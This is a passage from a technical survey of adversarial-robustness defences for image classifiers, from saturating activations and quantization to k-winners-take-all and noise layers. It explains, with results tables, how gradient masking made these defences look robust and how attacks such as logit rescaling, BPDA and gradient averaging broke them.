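$$L+\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}c(z_i^l),\qquad c(z)=\begin{cases}\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)) & \text{for the sigmoid,}\\ \max(0,z) & \text{for ReLU.}\end{cases}$$

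Here $z_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$. For the sigmoid, $c$ is its slope, which is at most 0.25 and falls to 0.018 at $z=4$. For ReLU, $c$ is the distance to the flat region. The penalty weight $\lambda$ increased gradually during training, because a heavy penalty at the start could have saturated the units before the network learned anything, and backpropagation can hardly change a saturated unit.

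On MNIST, under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the saturated convolutional network had 98.45% accuracy without having trained on any adversarial examples. An adversarially trained network had 83.83% accuracy and an ordinary one 5.62%.

### Flat maps and heavy-tailed weights

Nayebi and Ganguli gave two explanations for the robustness, the first of which concerns the shape of the function the network computes. They tracked the class probabilities of fully connected sigmoid networks along a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. The probabilities changed smoothly in the ordinary network, but in the saturated network they stayed constant over long stretches and then switched abruptly. At the switch, the ordinary network was sensitive to changes in several directions, and the saturated network was sensitive to changes in only one.

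They argued that an attacker who follows gradients would struggle to cross the long flat stretches. That is probably true, but making the search harder for one kind of attacker doesn't mean the nearest adversarial example is any farther from the image.

The second explanation does concern that distance. The saturated networks had heavy-tailed weights, with many values near zero and a few very large ones. Take a linear classifier that compares an image with two weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, at right angles to each other, and suppose the image equals $w_1$. The score for class 1 exceeds the score for class 2 by $\|w_1\|_2^2$. A perturbation of at most ε per pixel can reduce this lead by $\varepsilon\|w_2-w_1\|_1$, where the last term is the sum of the absolute differences. The attack therefore succeeds only if

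$$\varepsilon>\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1}.$$

Concentrating the weight in a few large entries makes the denominator small. The absolute values of a vector of length 1 sum to 100 if it has 10,000 equal entries, but to only 1 if it has a single nonzero entry. Relative to the brightness of the image, heavy-tailed random weights raised the threshold by almost 40% compared with normally distributed ones. Weights from a layer of the trained saturated network raised it by as much as 300% compared with those from the same layer of the ordinary network.

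This argument is the better of the two because it doesn't depend on what the attacker can compute. But it assumes that the image is identical to the weight vector, so making the weights heavy-tailed also makes the image heavy-tailed, whereas real digits don't change when the network's weights do.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks. Gradient descent usually fooled the ordinary network in fewer than ten steps. Against the saturated network, it failed in several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, even after 30 million steps. A second-order method, which also estimates how the gradient changes, had still failed in most cases after 1,000 steps.

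They took these failures as evidence of robustness, but their interpolation experiment suggests otherwise. The network's answer switched along one of the straight lines, which ran from a 3 to a 7. The description of the gradient attack mentions no limit on the total change to the image, so the attack could have reached images that the network classifies as a 7. It didn't find one in 30 million steps, so the gradient wasn't giving it useful directions.

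### How a slope becomes exactly zero

The computed gradient can be exactly zero because computers round numbers. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. If a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40, its exact output is 1 minus roughly $4\times10^{-18}$, which rounds to 1. The computer then calculates the slope as $\sigma(1-\sigma)=1\times0=0$, and backpropagation multiplies any gradient passing through the unit by zero.

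At an input of −40, the computed slope is about $4\times10^{-18}$, which a 32-bit floating-point number can represent. But backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. The product of three such slopes is about $8\times10^{-53}$, which is below the smallest positive 32-bit value, so it becomes zero too.

FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient as small as $10^{-18}$ is not a problem in itself. Once the gradient rounds to zero, though, its sign is lost, and multiplying by a large number won't recover it.

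Lowering the gain, the factor that multiplies the unit's input, does bring it back. At one tenth of the gain, the input of 40 becomes 4. The output changes only from 1 to 0.98, but the slope is now about 0.018. (The chain rule adds a factor of 0.1, which doesn't affect the sign.)

The same arithmetic shows why saturation need not protect anything. Suppose a unit has an input of 4 and someone multiplies its weights and bias by ten. Its input is now 40 and its computed slope is zero. But any change to the image now shifts the input ten times as much, so the same perturbation still takes the unit to the midpoint of its curve, and the unit switches at the same images as before.

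### Brendel and Bethge's reply

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained three-layer, fully connected networks on MNIST with the saturation penalty and reproduced the original effect. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The remaining elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's, so they may have been little more than rounding errors.

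For 97.9% of the images, every element of the gradient was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left these images unchanged. The high accuracy under attack was therefore mostly accuracy on clean images. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the few images it did change.

To get a usable gradient for the sigmoid network, Brendel and Bethge made a copy with a lower gain, computed the FGSM perturbation on the copy and gave the perturbed image to the original network. In the saturated ReLU network, the problem was instead a saturated softmax, so they scaled down the layer that produces the class scores.

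| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM with the network's own gradient | FGSM with the stabilized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

A single step of FGSM, the weakest white-box attack in common use, left the saturated sigmoid network with less accuracy than the ordinary one. Brendel and Bethge checked that the distributions of weights and activations looked like the original ones, so these networks also had the heavy-tailed weights that were supposed to protect them. Whatever protection such weights give a linear classifier was not enough here.

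Brendel and Bethge described the change in gain as modest, but in their plot FGSM was highly successful only at gains below a thousandth of the original. A copy with such a low gain may no longer be saturated. This doesn't weaken the result, because the copy was used only to find a direction for the perturbation, and the accuracies in the table were measured on the original network. The attack resembles a transfer attack in which the substitute has the same weights as the target.

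The reply acknowledges that it was written without the original code and that it tested its own fully connected networks, not the convolutional network that had kept 98.45%. It concludes only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published an answer, and later work such as *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (Fontana, 2021) treats the defence as broken. That seems fair, because the convolutional network used the same penalty, and the 30-million-step attack would be expected to fail if the gradients had rounded to zero.

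### Saturation at the output

AutoAttack's score-ratio loss avoids the ReLU network's problem, which can arise in any very confident classifier. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is $p_i-y_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 200, the other's probability is about $10^{-87}$, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. Both gradients are then exactly zero. If the attacker divides the scores by 100, the difference falls to 2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the gradients become −0.12 and 0.12. The division doesn't change the order of the scores, so the network still gives every image the same label.

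Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, failed for the same reason. It trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and the second network's softmax saturates. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that attackers got past the defence by using the scores before the softmax.

The failure also occurs in networks with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks trained on images from voting ballots and found zero gradients in two of them, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-20. Both often assigned a probability of exactly 1 to one of the two classes, again because of the limits of floating-point numbers. A version of AutoAttack's score-ratio loss, modified because the original needs at least three classes, solved the problem. An evaluation that used only cross-entropy would have made these undefended networks look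 robust.

### Saturation without large weights

Fontana thought that the original idea was worth saving and blamed the weights for its failure. If every input to a unit can change by ε, and $P$ is the sum of the unit's positive weights, an attacker can raise the unit's input by up to $\varepsilon P$ through those weights alone. Saturation does not protect the unit if this change is large enough to move it from one flat region to the other. With $P=100$ and ε = 0.1, for example, the attacker can move a sigmoid's input from −5 to 5, which changes its output from 0.007 to 0.993.

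Fontana therefore rescaled the weights after every batch so that the positive ones add up to 1 and the negative ones to no more than 1 in magnitude, and changed the activation to $\sigma(8x)$. Through the positive weights, the same attack can now raise the sigmoid's input by at most 0.8, from −5 to −4.2, which raises its output from 0.007 to 0.015. Training still rewarded units for outputs close to 0 or 1, and it also favoured units whose inputs tend to be active together.

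This avoids the rounding to zero that affected the earlier networks. With inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum stays between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid's input stays between −8 and 8. At either end of that range the slope is about 0.0003, which is small but won't round to zero when multiplied over a few layers.

Fontana tested a four-layer network on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale:

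| ε | Ordinary training, FGSM | Fontana's network, FGSM | Fontana's network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, and PGD does more damage than FGSM, as expected when gradients are usable. Some of the gain may well be real. But four changes were made to the network at once, so the table can't show how much saturation contributed, and limiting the weights restricts the growth of a perturbation even without saturation. The output could also still be saturated. An attack with rescaled scores, like the one on the ReLU network, would be an easy way to check.

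### Putting a ceiling on ReLU

A bounded ReLU saturates by construction. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the ordinary ReLU with

$$f_t(x)=\min(\max(x,0),\,t),$$

usually with $t=1$. If an attack raises a unit's input from 1.2 to 1.7, the output stays at 1 and the change disappears. If it raises the input from 0.3 to 0.8, the whole change gets through.

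Zantedeschi and colleagues supported the idea with a bound. The layer-by-layer bound of Szegedy and colleagues can be enormous for a ReLU network, but with the ceiling, no unit can change by more than $t$, whatever the weights are. This new bound is correct but weak. It is the same for a faint perturbation as for a completely different image, and it allows every unit to go from 0 to $t$, which would be enough to replace a cat's features with a dog's. If 100 capped units feed a score through weights of 0.5, the score can still move by $50t$.

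In their tests on MNIST, under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the ceiling raised accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% for a plain convolutional network but lowered it from 61.88% to 58.51% for a network with a skip connection.

The full defence also trained the network on images with random Gaussian noise, and the noise seems to account for most of the benefit. When Zantedeschi and colleagues ran five kinds of transfer attack on CIFAR-10, noise training with an ordinary ReLU beat noise training with a bounded ReLU in all five, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. On MNIST, noise training alone cut the average sensitivity of the loss to small input changes from 0.0609 to 0.0244. Adding the bounded ReLU raised it to 0.0753, higher than for the undefended network.

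Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description, since they couldn't get the code, and ran an attack that they had published earlier, without changing it. The attack looks for the closest image that the network puts in a chosen wrong class. It minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;0\Big),$$

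where $t$ now stands for the chosen class, $Z$ gives the scores before the softmax, and a search sets the constant $c$. The second term reaches zero as soon as the chosen class has the highest score. Because the attack uses the scores directly, a saturated softmax can't stop it.

It succeeded on every image. An attack with no fixed budget ought to, so the more useful result is how far it had to move the images. These are the average Euclidean distances for the first 1,000 test images, with random target classes:

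| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The ceiling alone increased the distance by 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. It made no consistent difference when added to noise training. The whole defence increased the distance by about a quarter on MNIST and a fifth on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner point out that adversarial training does considerably better. The bounded ReLU therefore failed differently from the saturating networks, because it left the gradient good enough for a standard attack and removed almost none of the adversarial examples. This is the BRELU defence that had done well against universal perturbations in the PeerNets comparison.

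### Rounding the activations

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, used it on the activations as a defence. They passed each value through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, rescaled the result to a value $y'$ between 0 and 1, and rounded it to one of $2^n$ levels:

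$$y_n=\frac{2\,\mathrm{round}\big((2^n-1)\,y'\big)}{2^n-1}-1.$$

With two bits, the possible outputs are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A perturbation that moves a value from −0.20 to −0.04 has no effect, because both round to −0.33. One that moves it from −0.04 to 0.04 changes the output from −0.33 to 0.33, about eight times the original change. Like MeanSparse, rounding removes some perturbations and magnifies others. It also makes the activation discontinuous, as does k-winners-take-all, which keeps only a layer's largest activations.

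Rakin and colleagues combined rounding with adversarial training. In one version the thresholds between levels were fixed, and in the other the network learned them. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are averages of five runs:

| Activations | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 87.59% | 58.16% | 48.70% |
| 1 bit, fixed thresholds | 81.43% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1 bit, learned thresholds | 83.16% | 76.09% | 77.62% |
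| 2 bits, learned thresholds | 85.76% | 76.37% | 79.83% |
| 3 bits, learned thresholds | 84.17% | 74.51% | 75.01% |

A gain of 31 points over adversarial training would be extraordinary, but the last two columns give reason to doubt it. For every network with learned thresholds, PGD does less damage than FGSM. PGD can take the same kind of step as FGSM and then improve on it, so at equal budgets it should do at least as much damage. With ordinary ReLU, PGD does almost ten points more damage. The reversal suggests that PGD followed misleading gradients. This may have affected the training too, since it relies on PGD to find its adversarial examples. Interest in smooth activations also comes from wanting better gradients for adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues also ran a query attack and a transfer attack and concluded that the defence greatly improves robustness, but those tests don't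 explain the reversal.

### Attacks on binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, examined the extreme case, in which each weight is either −1 or 1. Some of their networks had binary activations as well. They had no adversarial training, yet PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale seemed to show considerable robustness on CIFAR-10:

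| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, one random start | PGD, 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

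Binary activations are associated with lower accuracy under attack in the ResNet but higher accuracy in VGG-16. This difference is easier to explain if the scores depend on how well gradients pass through each architecture than if binary activations remove perturbations in general. VGG-16 lacks the skip connections that help gradients pass through a ResNet.

Other checks also suggested that the gradients were the problem. More PGD steps did not make the attack stronger, and perturbations computed on a full-precision network were more effective against the binary network than white-box PGD.

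Gupta and Ajanthan traced the problem to the two factors of the gradient that an attacker uses. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of an error signal, $p-y$, and the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. The attack fails if either factor vanishes. In Brendel and Bethge's experiments, the saturated sigmoid units had made the Jacobian vanish, while the saturated softmax of the ReLU network had made the error signal vanish.

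Their remedy is to multiply all the scores by a constant $\beta$ before the softmax, which turns the gradient into

$$(p(\beta)-y)\,\beta J.$$

If $\beta$ is too large, the softmax saturates and the first factor vanishes. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the whole product vanishes because $\beta$ is itself a factor. One of the two methods sets $\beta$ to the inverse of the Jacobian's average singular value, which measures how strongly the network magnifies changes, and then keeps the probability of the correct class well below 1. The other picks the $\beta$ at which the gradient responds most to small changes in the image.

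Gradient attacks using the rescaled scores succeeded on nearly every image against both kinds of binary network. Since $\beta$ doesn't change the order of the scores, the adversarial examples also fool the original network within the same budget. A single constant can't restore the gradient in directions where the Jacobian is zero, so attacking badly saturated sigmoid units would still require the lower-gain copy.

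Gupta and Ajanthan did not attack the defence by Rakin and colleagues, which probably has some real robustness because it uses adversarial training. But rescaling strengthened attacks on other adversarially trained networks, so the 79.83% figure should be tested the same way before anyone relies on it.

Rounding can also hinder query attacks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) found that two of them, including Square Attack, did worse than usual against quantized networks on small devices, and attributed this to gradient masking. Square Attack uses no gradient, so the likelier reason is that small changes to the image often leave the rounded scores the same. Decision-based attacks had high success rates but required too many queries to be practical on such devices.

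Milder rounding seems neither to remove the weakness nor to hide the gradient. *AERIAL* (2026) compared full-precision and 8-bit versions of networks that classify brain recordings. In one comparison, a white-box attack left 22.8% accuracy at full precision and 22.5% to 22.6% with 8 bits. Perturbations computed on the full-precision network were almost equally effective against the 8-bit versions, leaving 22.7% to 22.8% accuracy.

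## Can a discontinuous or random layer defeat an attacker?

Quantized networks often have useless gradients as a side effect of rounding. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes an activation function that deliberately ruins the gradient by making the network's output jump at closely spaced points. Other defences add randomness inside the network, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. Attackers responded by averaging many gradients, which reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all networks to almost zero and removed most or all of the gain from several random layers. Noise can still give some real protection, but only if it changes the label the network gives on average.

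### Keeping only the largest outputs

The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) replaces ReLU. It keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer's output $y$ and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k=1$, only the largest entry is kept, so the output (3.0, 2.9, 0.5) becomes (3.0, 0, 0). Raising the second entry by 0.05 changes nothing, because 2.95 is still not the largest value. Raising it by 0.15 makes it 3.05, and the result becomes (0, 3.05, 0). A change of 0.15 has therefore moved the result by a Euclidean distance of about 4.3. The gradient at the original point does not reveal this jump, because the derivative with respect to the second entry is zero until that entry becomes the largest.

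In a convolutional network, the activation keeps the $k$ largest values across all of a layer's channels and positions, where $k$ is a fixed share γ of the layer's values. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 64 feature maps of 32×32 keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values. Networks with γ below 0.2 trained slowly, so Xiao and colleagues started with a larger γ and lowered it in small steps.

They did not claim to remove adversarial examples. Their stated aim was a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated".

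### Why the jumps block an attack but not training

When one unit replaces another among the winners, one column of the next layer's weights replaces another in the sum. The next layer's values therefore jump, which can change the winners there too. Between jumps the network is linear, so a gradient is valid only within one small piece of the input space.

Xiao and colleagues proved that these pieces are small in a wide layer with random weights. Let $m$ be the number of inputs and $\beta$ the squared length of the perturbation relative to that of the image, counting only the part at right angles to the image. (Multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves the winners as they were.) Any perturbation of at least this size almost certainly changes the set of winners if the layer's width is at least of the order of

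$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}.$$

The wider the layer, the smaller the perturbation that causes a jump. Reducing the share γ spaces the jumps further apart but makes each one larger. In tests on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at a γ of about 0.1.

The loss also jumps when training changes the weights, yet the networks trained without difficulty. Xiao and colleagues explained this with a second theorem, that different training images have no winners in common in a wide enough random layer. Training can then adjust the weights for one image with little effect on the others. In real networks the winners do overlap somewhat, but a small update changes them for only a few images. The training loss sums over many images, so these jumps barely change the total.

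An attacker has only one image, so a single discontinuity in the layer can dominate the loss. But the attacker can average over many copies of that image, each with different noise added.

### Averaging over the jumps

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, a ResNet-18 with k-WTA and ordinary training was 13.1% accurate under the most damaging attack that k-WTA's designers tried, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, accuracy was 50.7% with k-WTA and 43.6% with ReLU. The designers tested white-box attacks and one kind of black-box attack, the transfer attack.

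Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the released networks for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They also plotted the class scores along a random direction. The lead of the correct class stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again, although the largest perturbation in the plot changed the input by only 0.1%.

They therefore estimated the slope over a region as large as the budget. At each step, they drew $M=20{,}000$ random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs of opposite sign, and moved the image along

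$$g(x)\propto\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

Suppose the gradient on each piece combines a shared trend of strength 1 with an unrelated part of strength 50. A single gradient is then almost useless, but averaging 20,000 independent ones divides the unrelated part by about 141, which leaves 0.35, less than the trend. An average of gradients still omits the jumps between pieces. Tramèr and colleagues also discuss estimating the slope from differences in the loss, which would include the jumps.

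After 100 steps, the ordinary network's accuracy had fallen from the claimed 13.1% to 0%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy had fallen from 50.0%, the figure Tramèr and colleagues quote, to 0.16%. The attack needs two million gradients per image, but as Athalye and colleagues argue, a longer attack time does not make a defence more robust.

Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail because the attacker would need a smooth approximation at every layer, and the errors would build up. They may have been right, but the averaging attack doesn't need one.

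### Why adversarial training got worse

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 43.6% accuracy under attack with ReLU but only 0.16% with k-WTA, so the new activation removed nearly all the robustness gained from adversarial training. The comparison is slightly uneven because the ReLU network was not tested with the averaging attack. However, stronger attacks usually lower the accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only a few percentage points, much less than the gap of more than 40 points here.

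PGD finds adversarial examples against k-WTA only by chance, so most of the images used in adversarial training are far from the worst ones within the perturbation budget. The network learns to classify these weaker images but is not trained on the ones that a better attack will find. Training with the averaged gradient would fix this in principle, but seven steps of 20,000 gradients each would take 140,000 backward passes per image per epoch.

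Tramèr and colleagues suspected that these large jumps in the scores could themselves also create errors close to images that a smoother network would classify correctly and confidently.

### Jumps at the input

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, had already shown the same pattern. It replaces each colour value with a row of digits, one per threshold, and a digit is 1 if the value exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The aim was to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

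Because the digits have no useful derivative, the designers wrote their own gradient attack on the encoded values and also used it for adversarial training. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031 without adversarial training and 80% with it.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. Their stand-in for each digit was a ramp that rises as the value moves above the threshold. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust, for the same reason as with k-WTA. One of the designers' own results should have been a warning, because adversarial examples from a standard adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

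### What noise can and cannot change

Random layers are harder to judge because noise can either make each gradient unreliable while leaving the network's average answer the same, or change the average answer.

Suppose a classifier picks a class by the sign of a weighted sum $s(x)$. If a layer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the sum, the probability of the positive class becomes $\Phi(s(x)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This exceeds one half exactly when $s(x)$ is positive, so the noise doesn't change the most likely label of any image. Adversarial examples for the noise-free classifier therefore still fool the noisy one on most draws.

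Suppose a network correctly classifies all points near an image except those in a strip 0.01 wide. An attacker moves the image to the middle of the strip, but the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the strip. The noisy image lands inside the strip on only about 4% of draws, so the most likely label is correct and the attack usually fails. Noise can remove small regions of error in this way, but it does not move a flat boundary. Training with the noise can move the boundary further from the images, and randomised smoothing derives a robustness guarantee from this kind of averaging over noise.

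EOT computes the gradient of the average, which helps to distinguish the two effects. If accuracy collapses under EOT, the noise was mainly hiding the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports a defence whose accuracy didn't collapse. EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against it, and gradient-based attacks were stronger than the gradient-free Square Attack. The defence's gradients were evidently usable, but only a comparison with a noise-free copy could show how much the noise contributed.

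### Dropping activations and adding noise

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, randomly sets some of each layer's activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. For example, if a layer keeps an activation of 2 half the time and doubles it whenever it is kept, the output is either 4 or 0, which averages to 2. Because the layer's average output hardly changes, there is little reason to expect the averaged classifier to be more robust.

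The defence's designers had tested it only with single-step attacks that used one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at each step and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten draws, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%, so the attack's success did not depend on lucky draws.

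Parametric noise injection adds Gaussian noise to a layer's weights or outputs and lets the network learn how much. If $v_i$ is a weight or activation, the layer uses

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise and $\alpha_i$ is learned during adversarial training. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, compared networks with and without it. The table shows an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with noise in the weights and 25 draws per step for EOT:

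| Budget and network | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, no noise | 82.90% | 65.44% | – |
| 2/255, one noise level per layer | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255, no noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| 4/255, one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| 4/255, one noise level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Noise seems to add about ten points at the larger budget, but under EOT the noisy networks do worse than the plain one. Popovic and colleagues found the same in all ten ResNet-50 comparisons and in a vision transformer. Yet the defence had passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks for gradient masking, which Svoboda and colleagues also relied on for PeerNets.

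The noise may have weakened the attack during training as well as during testing, which would explain both the higher clean accuracy and the lower robustness. Adversarial training with a weaker attack lowers clean accuracy less but also leaves the network less robust.

### A noisy visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) introduced VOneNet, which replaces the start of a network with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. Fixed Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given direction and width, feed two kinds of simulated cell. The model then adds random noise whose variance is proportional to the response, as in real neurons. Ignoring a scaling step, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for a response of 4, and 10 for a response of 100.

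Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets outperformed the networks they were built from by 18%, and the best existing defences by 3%, on a benchmark combining white-box attacks with common image corruptions such as blur. Their attacks used EOT, averaging gradients over ten draws, so a lack of EOT can't explain the result.

The size of the budget explains much more. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the front end on a small CIFAR-10 network and attacked it at 8/255. They say the original comparison had looked much better because its attacks were one sixteenth as strong. They also tried a standard wavelet transform in place of the model of V1:

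| Front end | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with its own noise | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| V1 model with uniform Gaussian noise (0.35) | 63.01% | 0.01% | 7.22% |
| V1 model, no noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise (0.2) | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| None, adversarially trained | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

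AutoAttack is a stronger set of attacks than plain PGD, so it should leave lower accuracy, but in every noisy network it leaves much higher accuracy. The noise evidently interferes with AutoAttack, so the lower figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy. By that estimate, the V1 model has little more than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, although it beats adversarial training when judged by AutoAttack alone. The wavelet network comes closer to adversarial training but loses 12 points of clean accuracy.

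Su and Kempe describe the V1 model's robustness as slight but genuine. A plausible mechanism, given in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), is that a small attack moves the noisy layer's response no further than the noise already moves it for a clean image. Adversarially trained networks instead keep the response itself more stable. If an attack shifts one unit by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the clean and attacked responses overlap by 92%. An attack sixteen times as large shifts it by 3.2 standard deviations, and the overlap drops to 11%. The same noise can therefore give real protection against tiny attacks but very little against attacks of the usual size.

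*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach to earlier stages of vision but removes the noise generator from its VOneNets.

### Random filters and random winners

Random projection filters, which Dong and Xu proposed in 2023, replace some of a network's convolutional filters with random ones. According to *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), the network draws new random filters for each training example and again when it classifies an image, and trains only its remaining weights. The attacker therefore never has the exact filters the network will use.

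The method is still in use. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses random filters to make white-box attacks harder, but replaces only some of the filters because too many random ones add noise and hinder training. The robustness of these filters is uncertain because no independent test with a large number of EOT draws seems to have been published. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* also offers a version that is easier to test. It fixes the random filters before training, trains several such networks and takes a majority vote, so an attacker has to deal with the vote but not with new random draws.

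Stochastic local winner-takes-all combines randomness with the competition of k-WTA. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) divided each layer into small groups of units and let one unit per group pass on its value. The winner is random, and a unit with a larger value is more likely to win:

$$P(\text{unit } u \text{ wins})=\frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_{u'}e^{h_{u'}}}.$$

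For the values (3.0, 2.9, 0.5), the probabilities are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. Raising the second value to 3.05 changes them to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04. In k-WTA the same change transferred the whole output to another unit, but here the average output changes only slightly. Because the average is a smooth function, an attacker who can estimate it can use gradient ascent on it.

*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) added adversarial training to such networks and reported results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The largest network kept 84.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 55.78% for the same architecture with ReLU. Under AutoAttack it kept 82.60%, compared with 65.88% for the best of the other defences listed in the paper. When AutoAttack's two versions of PGD used EOT with 20 draws, accuracy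 was 82.55% and 79.00%.

There are good reasons to wait for an independent test, which does not seem to exist yet. Clean accuracy rose from 85.41% to 92.26%, a larger rise than with noise injection, which again suggests a weak attack during training. The usual form of EOT may also be incomplete here, because the image affects the probability of each winner as well as its output. If $p_w(x)$ is the probability of a set of winners $w$ and $f_w(x)$ the resulting output, then

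$$\nabla_x\sum_w p_w(x)f_w(x)=\sum_w p_w\nabla_x f_w+\sum_w f_w\nabla_x p_w.$$

Averaging gradients with the winners held fixed gives only the first sum. An adaptive attack should include the second sum, for example by replacing the random choice with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Panousis and colleagues already use such an approximation in training.

### How many draws are enough?

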